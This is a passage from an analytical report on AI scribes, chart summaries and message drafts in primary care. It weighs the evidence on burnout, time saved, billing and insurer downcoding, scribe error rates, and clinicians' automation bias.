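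Burnout was a primary outcome in the Wisconsin trial. The researchers measured it by combining questions from a standard Stanford questionnaire on exhaustion and on feeling detached from patients and colleagues. Participants started with an average score of about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scribe lowered it by 0.44 points. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfillment, the other primary outcome, rose by 0.14 points, which wasn't significant by the trial's standard.

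Studies without a comparison group report similar or larger changes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, a drop of 13 percentage points, or about a quarter. The paper also reports 74% lower odds of burnout, but this estimate from a statistical model doesn't mean that 74% of the burned-out clinicians recovered.

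A drop like this may overstate the scribe's effect. Clinicians are most likely to volunteer for help with their notes when things are going badly, and some would have felt better a month later without it. Those who dislike the scribe may stop using it and ignore the second questionnaire, which would leave a higher share of satisfied users in the "after" group than in the "before" group. Thirty days may also be too short for the novelty to wear off.

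Selection of this kind could affect another pair of surveys, at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and Emory Healthcare in Georgia. According to HealthDay (2025), the two systems enrolled 1,430 clinicians in their scribe pilots, and the study covered people who had used the tool for at least 42 days. Anyone who abandoned the scribe in the first month wouldn't have qualified. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that, at Emory, the share who felt that documentation had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%, which means about two-thirds still didn't describe the effect as positive.

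Randomization removes most of these problems but not the effect of expectations. Everyone in a scribe trial knows whether they have a scribe. Clinicians who get one may answer the questionnaire more positively because they expected it to help, and those still waiting for one may be disappointed. Researchers could hide which of two scribes a clinician is using, but there is no convincing placebo for software that writes notes.

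Combining the studies hasn't produced a firm answer. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis that included 13 studies of AI scribes, rates the evidence on scribes as limited. The burnout results it pooled vary so much that a new study could plausibly find no improvement. Abridge and DAX Copilot dominate the research, and Elation's Note Assist could do better or worse than either.

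Still, both trials found less exhaustion, in different health systems and with three different tools, so it is plausible that many of the 48% of Elation's clinicians who reported less stress or burnout do feel better. The trials lasted only months, so it is unclear whether these clinicians will still feel better in 2028.

### Feeling relieved without saving much time

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), from UCSF, is the most direct test of clinicians' own estimates of time saved. It surveyed 252 physicians who had chosen to use an AI scribe and compared each physician's answer with their EHR logs. In the survey, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time, and only ten said it increased it. But there was no significant association between the time physicians thought they had saved and the time they had actually saved.

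Physicians whose note time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. For those who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, the chance was only 43%, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

Physicians may still have saved time despite the lack of an association. Average note time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although the study had no comparison group. Nearly everyone reported a saving, so there was little variation in the answers to compare with the logs. Still, the result makes it unwise to treat individual estimates as measurements, and Elation's figure of 12 minutes per visit depends on doing so.

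Much of the relief seems to come from something other than saved time. At UCLA, DAX users saved almost no note time, yet their task load fell by 39.9 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 71.9), compared with 31.7 points among Nabla users, who did save time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the JAMA study, considers the minutes saved "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout", according to Mass General Brigham, where she is chief health information officer.

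Less mental effort most likely explains the drop in burnout. Without a scribe, a physician has to remember what the patient said while doing the exam, and may not write it down until several patients later. With a scribe, the physician only has to correct a draft. In the study that found the 13-point drop in burnout, clinicians' ratings of the mental load of note-writing improved by 2.64 points on a ten-point scale, according to HealthDay.

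Clinicians may also finish their notes sooner. In the pilot with the 7.5-minute notes, the median time clinicians took to close a visit's record fell from 24.4 hours to 17.3, while it rose slightly in the comparison group. Finishing notes earlier leaves clinicians with fewer incomplete charts to worry about in the evening, even if they spend the same amount of time on them.

Clinicians in the burnout study also rated their ability to give patients undivided attention about two points higher on a ten-point scale. Patients may notice too. In interviews with the Wisconsin researchers, 20 patients of participating clinicians described the clinicians as more present and attentive and less occupied with the computer. They were the only ones of 856 invited patients who took part, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject, but they had less reason than the clinicians to justify the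 software. The 46% of Elation's clinicians who felt more engaged with patients were probably describing the same change.

Expectations probably also add to the time savings that clinicians report. In a 2024 survey by Elation Health, 65% of its customers already believed that AI could give them more time and focus for patients. A clinician who expects a tool to save time may remember the evening she finished early and forget the one she spent fixing a bad draft. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, ten of the 66 participants described after-hours work as "rare". In the logs for the whole group, it fell by about 11 minutes a day, if it fell at all. The ten were frequent users, so they may have done better than average, but their account is much more positive than the measurements.

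Relief is worth having for a clinician even if AI saves no time. Actual time savings matter more to a practice owner, who can't schedule more patients just because clinicians feel they have more time.

### Chart summaries and message drafts

Elation's survey covered the company's whole platform, but there is far less research on AI that summarizes charts or drafts replies to patients than on AI scribes. In principle, both kinds of tool save time as a scribe does, by letting clinicians read instead of write or search. They also share a scribe's drawback, which is that the clinician has to read the AI's text before deciding whether to use it.

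For message drafts, simple arithmetic shows when they are worthwhile. Let w be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, r the time to read the draft, e the time to edit it, and p the share of drafts that the clinician uses. The average time saved per message is

p × (w − e) − r

Suppose a reply takes 60 seconds to write, an AI draft takes 20 seconds to read and editing it takes 30. A clinician who uses every draft saves 10 seconds per message, but if she uses only half of them, she loses an average of 5. She has to use two-thirds of the drafts to break even. Drafts save more time on long, routine replies than on one-line answers such as "yes, that's fine."

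Fierce Healthcare describes a study in npj Digital Medicine that shows signs of this trade-off. In the study, AI drafts saved time on patient messages, but clinicians kept each message open for longer, possibly because handling the draft took more mental effort. If so, drafts would have the opposite effect from scribes, which seem to reduce effort more reliably than time.

Most of the available evidence on AI summaries is opinion. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) covers survey data from 12 organizations that use Epic, the record system common in large hospitals. Clinicians who used at least one AI tool were 7 percentage points more likely to agree that their EHR made them efficient. The gap was 6 points for tools that summarize a shift or a hospital stay, and 9 points for tools that create orders. These figures compare clinicians who chose to use a tool with those who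 didn't. Summarizing a three-day hospital stay also differs from summarizing ten years of primary care.

Satisfaction rose with the number of AI tools up to four, then leveled off. Fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who used AI agreed that they had received adequate training in handling the text it produces.

How much time a chart summary saves depends mostly on how thoroughly the clinician checks it. A clinician who wants to know when a patient last had an eye exam can open one citation in Elation's summary faster than she could search the chart. If she opens all fifteen citations in a longer summary, she saves less time because she ends up reading much of the chart.

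## Do primary care practices need AI to stay in business?

There is no good evidence yet that a primary care practice needs AI to stay in business. A practice that bills insurers can often recover the cost of an AI scribe, but in the best studies the extra income is only a few thousand dollars a year per physician. The better argument is that AI could become necessary in the next few years. If most practices bill more with AI and insurers respond by cutting their rates, a practice without AI would get the lower rates without the extra billing.

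### How an independent practice makes money

The owner of an independent practice earns whatever remains after paying the bills. Under fee-for-service, that is

owner's income = (visits × average payment per visit) − overhead

Overhead includes staff wages, rent, software, malpractice insurance and supplies. Most of it stays the same however many patients come in that week, so a small change in revenue has a larger effect on the owner's income. If overhead is 60% of revenue, for example, a 3% cut in payments lowers the owner's income by 7.5% (3 ÷ 40).

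A direct primary care practice collects its monthly fee whether or not the patient comes in. Some value-based contracts add a bonus for good results, while others pay a fixed sum per patient, often more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Many practices combine several kinds of payment. Among Elation Health's customers who accept insurance, 27% also have membership or cash-pay arrangements, and another 18% have value-based ones.

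Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, bases its fees on relative value units (RVUs). It assigns each service units for the clinician's work (wRVUs), the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance, then multiplies the total by a dollar rate. That rate rose about 3%, from about $32.35 in 2025 to about $33.40 for most clinicians in 2026, mostly because of a one-year increase passed by Congress.

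### Financial worries in 2026

In the Primary Care Pulse, Elation's early 2026 survey of 280 clinicians, over 80% were concerned about their financial stability over the next several years. Asked for their top financial pressure, 64% named reimbursement from government and commercial insurers. Other common answers were staffing, technology and overhead.

In the same survey, 58% considered AI essential to the future of primary care. Elation Health's *New Survey*, a blog post about the results, describes AI as part of the "sustainability equation". But the main benefits it lists, less documentation time and lower burnout, aren't financial. An AI scribe can't change what Medicare pays for a given code, so it doesn't directly address the clinicians' main complaint. It can only help financially if it lets a practice see more patients, bill higher codes or spend less.

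The Pulse survey's 58% and the fall survey's 75% don't show growing agreement that AI is necessary. The surveys asked different questions, and the Pulse survey included clinicians who don't use AI, about 35% of the total. Depending on how those non-users answered, anywhere from about 35% to 89% of the AI users in the Pulse survey could have considered it essential.

Independent data also show pressure on practices, though mostly on larger ones. *AMGA 2026 Survey* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 451 medical groups with nearly 188,000 clinicians, an average of more than 400 per group. Pay rose 4.3% in 2025. Greater output, measured in wRVUs, funded about half of the increase, and payment rates contributed little. In primary care, visits fell by 2.2% while wRVUs rose by 2.0%, so the average visit carried about 4% more wRVUs (1.020 ÷ 0.978 = 1.043). Pennic attributes this to sicker patients,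 but more detailed notes could have the same effect.

These worries make the fall survey's results puzzling. Three quarters of clinicians expected AI to become necessary for sustainability, but only 1% ranked seeing more patients as their top use for saved time. Under fee-for-service, saved time brings in no revenue unless clinicians use it for billable work, so most of them presumably expect AI to help them financially in some other way.

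### More visits

Clinicians with an AI scribe do see slightly more patients. In the JAMA study of five academic health systems, they had half a visit more per week than colleagues without one. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* puts the added revenue at $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. That works out at

($167 × 12) ÷ (0.5 × 52) = $77 per extra visit

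Healthcare Dive reports that the $167 could be a "conservative lower bound". The figure covers evaluation and management, the billing category for ordinary office visits, so it presumably leaves out vaccines and tests.

The clinicians in that study had only about 20 visits a week, according to Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, so an extra half a visit is a 2.5% increase. The same percentage increase would give a family physician with 80 visits a week two more. But she may not have room for them, because the roughly 25 minutes a scribe saves are spread across the day and don't form an open appointment unless someone rearranges the schedule.

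A study at UCSF found a somewhat larger effect. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, using about 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters gained 0.80 visits a week relative to the others (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.56) and 1.81 RVUs (0.86 to 2.75). At Medicare's 2025 rate, the RVUs are worth $3,044 a year:

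1.81 × 52 × $32.35 ≈ $3,044

UCSF set no new productivity targets for physicians who used the scribe, so the extra visits were voluntary. Physicians also chose whether to adopt it, and those who did may already have been planning to take on more work. UCSF researchers co-led the JAMA study, which may include some of the same physicians, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Scribe companies' customers report much larger increases. *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs* (Trang, 2026) reports that FMOL Health, a Louisiana health system, saw 22% more patients after it introduced a scribe from the company Suki, nearly eight times the 2.8% increase at UCSF. Trang doesn't mention a comparison group, and patient numbers can rise for other reasons, such as recently hired doctors filling their schedules.

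### Higher billing levels

Office visits have five billing levels, and most of the added revenue from scribes may come from billing visits at a higher level. Bobby DuPre, an FMOL executive and practicing rheumatologist, told Trang that burned-out clinicians often write only enough to support Level 3. A scribe's fuller note may show that the visit was complex or long enough for Level 4 or 5. Some scribes also prompt the clinician to add a diagnosis that came up in conversation but was left off the bill.

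At UCSF, higher billing per visit accounted for roughly half of the gain. According to UCSF's summary, RVUs rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%. Holmgren and colleagues measured a difference of 0.04 RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07), or about $1.29. If one billing level is worth $40, that is the same as moving one visit in 31 up a level. The study couldn't determine whether physicians were providing more services, coding more accurately or "upcoding" (billing a higher level than the visit justifies).

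Results from vendors' customers are again larger.

| Source of the figure | What changed | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA study, five academic systems | 0.5 more visits a week | $2,004 |
| UCSF | 1.81 more RVUs a week | $3,044 |
| FMOL Health, using Suki | 6.5% more Level 4 visits | $10,344 |
| An unnamed health system, using Suki | 7% more Level 4 and 5% more Level 5 visits | $12,048 |
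| Suki's own claim | – | $20,256 |

The unnamed system appears in *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology. PHTI took the figure from a KLAS report that Suki published. Similarly, *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites an 11% rise in wRVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure that came from the scribe company Abridge. These customers may have gained that much, but a company has little reason to publicize customers that gained nothing.

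Insurance claims show the same trend but not its cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at Level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But the analysis has no comparison group, and most scribe adoption came near the end of the period. New coding rules in 2021 also made it easier to bill by the complexity of decisions or by total time. In physician offices generally, the share of visits billed at Level 4 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

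Higher coding works differently under other forms of payment. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses. A scribe that captures every diagnosis raises the insurer's revenue. Dai and colleagues point out that the practice benefits only if its contract gives it a share of that money.

### Claims, staff and turnover

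AI could also help a practice collect more of what it bills. At UCSF, adopting a scribe didn't reduce the share of claims that insurers denied. It didn't increase the share either, which is reassuring because insurers might have rejected the higher codes. Software that checks claims before they go out seems better suited to reducing denials. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 45% of health systems use AI for work on denials. This shows that they expect it to help, but not how many denials it prevents.

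Savings on staff may matter more to a small practice. Elation reports that its billing software has cut manual work per claim by more than 70% since March 2026, according to Jasmine Pennic. If each claim used to take five minutes of staff time, a 70% cut would save 3.5 minutes per claim, or about 215 hours a year for a physician with 3,680 visits. At $25 an hour, that would save about $5,400 in wages. The software also looks for services that practices often forget to bill, such as Medicare's annual wellness visit.

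The practice saves that money only if it pays for fewer hours or avoids hiring someone. An owner who does the billing herself on Sundays gains free time, which she may value more than $5,400, but the practice saves no money and she has to pay for the billing subscription. The 70% figure comes from the company, which has not published an explanation of how it measured manual work.

Larger organizations can save money by employing fewer medical coders. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites one vendor's report that its software cut annual coding costs by more than $1 million in the emergency departments of a five-hospital system. A three-clinician practice probably has no full-time coding position to cut.

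The most valuable benefit might be keeping a clinician who would otherwise quit or cut her hours. Suppose a departure costs a practice $100,000 in recruitment and lost income. A scribe that costs $3,588 a year would pay for itself if it lowered the clinician's chance of leaving that year by 3.6 percentage points, say from 10% to 6.4%. This is plausible because clinicians with scribes report less exhaustion, but they may still retire or move. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health lists lower turnover costs among the hoped-for benefits of scribes, and is leading a nationwide study of how scribes affect health spending.

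Elation's customers seem unusually committed to primary care. Only 2% of those in the Pulse survey were considering leaving it, compared with up to 44% in national surveys. If that gap is real, an AI scribe could prevent few departures among them. The gap may partly reflect who answered, since clinicians who are thinking of leaving have little reason to fill in a software company's questionnaire.

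### Why insurers object

More revenue for practices means higher spending for insurers, who argue that they are getting nothing for it. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimates that AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in extra spending, at least $1.67 billion of it on outpatient care. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, explains that the estimate is based on commercial claims from 2022 to early 2025. In September, BCBSA added an estimate of $942 million over two years, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

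BCBSA's main example is anemia after childbirth. This diagnosis became much more common at some hospitals, but many of the patients never received treatments such as blood transfusions. BCBSA sees this as a sign that the software is finding conditions that don't matter clinically. A hospital could reply that mild anemia often needs only iron tablets and that doctors used to leave it off the bill. Claims data alone can't easily show which explanation is right, and hospital births are weak evidence about coding in a small primary care practice.

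Practices and vendors reply that earlier notes left real work unbilled. Some support comes from the American Academy of Family Physicians' estimate that undercoding a few visits a day costs $30,000 a year. At $40 per visit, that is 750 undercoded visits a year, or three to four per working day. But if most physicians undercoded that heavily and scribes corrected it, the gain at UCSF should have been much larger than $1.29 per visit.

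The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also rejects the insurers' account, calling the accusations "unsubstantiated" and attributing 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. This point is reasonable, but it concerns hospitals' costs and doesn't explain why the same doctor would bill more after getting a scribe.

Both sides can be partly right, because a Level 4 bill can be accurate even when the insurer used to pay less for the same kind of visit at Level 3. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, told Trang that investors, insurers and providers at a private meeting agreed that scribes increase coding intensity, but nobody there had a good answer to what should happen next.

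Employers and patients eventually pay for higher billing. The consulting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer health plans to rise 9% in 2027, and Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that PwC counts AI documentation among the largest causes. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* notes that patients who pay a percentage of each bill also pay more when a visit is billed at a higher level, perhaps for the same care. GAO considers the overall effect on spending uncertain.

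### What insurers have done

Some insurers now "downcode" visits, paying for them at a lower level than the practice billed. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many Level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. A Cigna spokesperson told Trang that the average difference is $50 per visit. Other insurers look for clinicians who bill higher levels than peers with similar patients.

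Downcoding can erase the revenue a scribe adds. If a scribe moves 90 visits a year up a level, at $40 more per visit, the practice gains $3,600. An insurer that downcodes 72 visits, at $50 less per visit, cancels that gain. Those 72 could include the kinds of visits that the physician had correctly billed at Level 4 for years.

A practice can appeal, but appeals take staff time, and a small practice has little to spare. By then Elation will usually have deleted the transcript, so the practice may have only the note to support its case.

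PHTI reports that several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew such policies after providers and state regulators objected, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. Participants in the institute's workshop generally favored lowering prices instead. One proposal was to adjust payment for Level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises, which could happen at any practice in its first months with a scribe.

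### The cost for one physician

Take a family physician who sees 20 patients a day, four days a week, for 46 weeks a year. That is 3,680 visits.

AI scribes cost $99 to $299 per clinician per month, according to Skila AI, an AI news site and not a particularly strong source. The Wisconsin practice that turned down a scribe would have paid about $500 per clinician. The table shows what would cover each cost. It uses $77 per extra visit, from the JAMA study, and $40 for a visit billed one level higher, the top of Trilliant Health's illustrative $10 to $40 range. The last column assumes a membership practice that charges $80 a month.

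| Monthly price | Yearly cost | Extra visits needed | Or visits billed one level higher | Or extra members, in a membership practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | $1,188 | 16 | 30 | 2 |
| $299 | $3,588 | 47 | 90 | 4 |
| $500 | $6,000 | 78 | 150 | 7 |

To cover a cost of $299 a month, the physician needs to add about one visit a week or bill 2.4% of her visits one level higher. If the higher level adds only $10 per visit, she needs to bill nearly 10% of her visits that way.

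The UCSF results suggest what she could expect without adding any visits. An extra 0.04 RVUs per visit gives

0.04 × $32.35 × 3,680 ≈ $4,800 a year

with a range from about $2,400 to $8,300. She would come out about $1,200 ahead at $299 a month and $1,200 behind at $500. This assumes that a family physician gains as much per visit as UCSF's mix of specialists and that every insurer pays Medicare's rate without downcoding. At $77 per visit, her practice takes in about $283,000 a year, so even the full $4,800 is less than 2% of revenue. It wouldn't rescue a practice that was losing money.

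A cheaper scribe changes the result more than a better one would. Doximity offers its scribe free to verified US clinicians, though Dai and colleagues note that it doesn't connect directly to the record system, so someone has to transfer the notes. If free scribes become good enough for most practices, cost may stop mattering, and having a scribe may no longer give a practice an advantage.

Billing levels don't matter to a practice that charges a membership fee, so the scribe is only an expense unless it helps attract or keep members. At $299 a month, it would need to attract or keep four to cover its cost. That seems achievable if patients notice their doctor looking at them instead of the screen. An owner might also buy it because she dislikes typing, and with 500 members it would cost 60 cents per member per month.

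### Who gets the gain

A practice owner can decide whether to use saved time to go home or see another patient, and she bears the consequences either way. An employed physician may not have that choice.

Hughes reports that more than 40% of doctors in Doximity's August 2026 survey thought they should receive most of the savings if AI helps them work faster. A fifth already faced higher productivity expectations because of AI, and 42% were concerned about facing them in the future. Most also expected to earn more if they kept up with AI.

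If the physician in the example used her 25 saved minutes for one more visit a day, she would add 184 visits a year, worth about $14,000. That is about three times what she could expect from higher coding, so an employer would be tempted to require the extra visit. But doing so would probably take away some of the relief that made the scribe popular.

Health systems are already asking for a financial return from AI scribes. Mac Boyter, a research director at KLAS, told Trang about a medical information executive who called scribes "magic" in 2023 and now also wants them to raise payments per visit. A physician whose pay depends on wRVUs shares in the return from higher coding and extra visits, while one on a fixed salary gets a share only if she negotiates it.

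### Useful, profitable or necessary?

A tool is useful if clinicians work better or feel better with it, profitable if it brings in more than it costs, and necessary if a practice would fail without it. There is good evidence that AI scribes are useful. They are probably profitable for a fee-for-service practice that pays a low price, but at $500 a month that is uncertain. There is much less financial evidence for chart summaries and message drafts.

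None of these studies followed practices to see which closed, so they can't show that AI is necessary. About a third of the clinicians in Elation's Pulse survey didn't use AI early in 2026, and their practices were still open, which is some evidence that practices don't need it, at least for now.

Necessity could come later, through the insurers' response. Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, expects insurers to cut rates for everyone, and told Trang that the losers would include the solo primary care doctor in a poor neighborhood. Suppose scribes raise billing per visit by 3%, 60% of practices use them, and insurers cut rates just enough to keep total spending unchanged. The new rate, as a share of the old one, is

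1 ÷ (1 + 0.60 × 0.03) = 0.982

Practices without an AI scribe lose 1.8% of their revenue, while those with one gain about 1.2% before paying for it. If nearly every practice adopts one, that gain disappears, and the practices still without one lose 2.9%. With overhead at 60% of revenue, a 2.9% loss is about 7% of the owner's income. That might force a practice that was barely breaking even to close, but it would not close a healthy one.

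On this account, clinicians could be right that AI will become necessary, even if it never increases their income. The practices least able to afford it would be most at risk. PHTI notes that organizations without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and more often independent, and that broad payment cuts would affect them even though they never billed the extra codes. The forecast assumes that insurers can impose such cuts, which some have already had to withdraw, and that scribes will still cost money. It applies much less to membership practices, because insurers don't set their fees.

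## Can clinicians stay in charge of what AI produces?

Clinicians can keep the final decision over what AI produces, but they may approve a draft without noticing its mistakes. In experiments, physicians did clearly worse with wrong AI advice than with correct advice, even when they were free to ignore it. This makes it harder for clinicians to stay in charge while AI assists them, which 91% of those in Elation's survey want, according to Pennic.

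Being in charge can mean approving each output before it takes effect, such as signing a note that Note Assist drafted. It can mean being able to reverse what the software has done, such as automatically merging identical medications. It can also mean being responsible for the result, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

A clinician who signs twenty AI drafts without reading them has approved every one, could have changed any of them, and would be responsible if one harmed a patient. She could be in charge in all of these ways without preventing any errors.

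### How often are AI drafts wrong?

A clinician who sees twenty patients a day could expect about one AI-drafted note a day to contain a potentially serious error, based on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians, most of them in family or internal medicine, to check some of the AI drafts of their own notes and rate the risk of leaving any mistakes uncorrected. Of the 356 drafts they checked, 68% had no problems, but 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm. One draft added an instruction the physician had not proposed, to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

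Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial scribes in Bristol, England. They played each scribe the same eight consultations, performed by actors, and compared its summaries with human-checked transcripts. Every scribe made errors. The median number of omissions per consultation was one for the best products and six for the worst.

The table compares the errors in the two studies. "Serious" means a severity rating of four or five out of five.

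| Type of error | Davis: share of errors | Davis: share rated serious | Bristol: share of errors | Bristol: share rated serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 45% | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| Invented something | 29% | 22% | 8% | 19% |
| Misreported something from the visit | 23% | 15% | 8% | 18% |
| Biased wording or content | 3% | 2 of 4 errors | – | – |

In both studies, an invention was more likely to be serious than an omission. But omissions were so common in the Bristol study that they still made up 60% of the serious errors.

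Omissions were a much smaller share of the errors at Davis than at Bristol, possibly because the Davis physicians overlooked some. They judged the drafts from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, while the Bristol reviewers had a transcript. A physician who has forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight won't notice that the note leaves it out. Unlike Bristol, Davis also counted an omission only if the physician would have included the detail.

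Some of what AI scribes make up is hard to spot because it is plausible. In the Bristol consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis the clinician hadn't mentioned, typically benign enlargement of the prostate. That is a common cause of such symptoms, so a hurried reader might well miss the addition.

Published error rates can look much lower than these when researchers count sentences instead of notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47% contained an invention. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one invention is

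1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 26%

Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the invented statements could affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, about 12% of such notes would contain one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult visits. Error rates also depend on the definition used. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions.

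The Davis pilot took place in the summer of 2024, and the Bristol tests ended in January 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so current error rates are probably lower. Error rates also vary between products, so Elation's customers can't learn from these figures how often Note Assist makes mistakes.

### Do clinicians notice when AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on it. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced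 radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

These figures overstate the danger in ordinary practice because 30 percent of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than in systems that clinics use, and no patient depended on the answers. But the figures show that experience reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

Clinicians can also rely too much on AI when it leaves something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read without AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. The same could happen with a chart summary, since a clinician who sees no mention of a kidney problem may stop looking for one.

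Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

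The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

A Spanish experiment comes closest to primary care. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and the list included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it.

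When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. The 17-point difference suggests that some physicians accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but it could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and gave the unassisted physicians no reference materials, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a real clinic. At least one of them is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

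In another experiment that Sánchez cites, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Clinicians can control AI output better when it is easy to check. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as reaching one independently.

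*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong answers more often. This is a concern for primary care because clinicians often use AI search tools for questions outside their specialty, where they are least able to recognize a bad answer.

### Why careful clinicians miss errors

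Errors are hard to find when most drafts are fine. A clinician who has read fifty good notes in a row has little reason to expect a problem in the next one, and she may have another patient waiting. Physicians at Davis left 14.9% of notes unedited, though they may have read those notes and found nothing to fix, since most drafts had no problems. But one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, and differences in draft quality probably don't explain a gap that large.

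Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. To find one, the clinician has to compare the draft with her memory of the visit, but part of the appeal of a scribe is not having to remember everything. Elation's chart summaries have the same weakness, since they don't indicate which documents the software never read.

Review can still remove most errors. In a study of speech-recognition software, human review reduced the share of notes with a significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. But dictation errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while the model's mistakes usually read smoothly.

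### How much checking is worth the time?

The table shows how many notes with a serious error the family physician from the previous section would sign in a year if she used an AI scribe for every visit. She sees 20 patients a day and 3,680 a year. The table uses the Davis error rate and a lower rate of 1%, which a better scribe might achieve. The detection rates are assumptions.

| | 5.3% of drafts have a serious error | 1% of drafts have a serious error |
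|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 195 | 37 |
| Signed uncorrected if she catches 90% | 20 | 4 |
| Signed uncorrected if she catches 50% | 98 | 18 |

A better scribe therefore doesn't guarantee safer notes. If she trusts it more and her detection rate drops from 90% to 50%, her inattention cancels almost all of the improvement, and she signs 18 notes with serious errors instead of 20.

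Most of these errors would never hurt anyone. The patient or the pharmacist might notice the wrong dose, or nobody might act on it.

Suppose that reading a note carefully takes 45 seconds longer than skimming it, and raises her detection rate from 50% to 90%. The extra reading takes 15 minutes a day, or 46 hours a year. With the weaker scribe, she would catch 78 more serious errors a year, or one for about every 35 minutes of extra reading. With the better one, she would catch about 15 more, or one for about every three hours. Careful reading is probably still worthwhile with the better scribe, but it would feel much less rewarding, which helps explain why people stop doing it.

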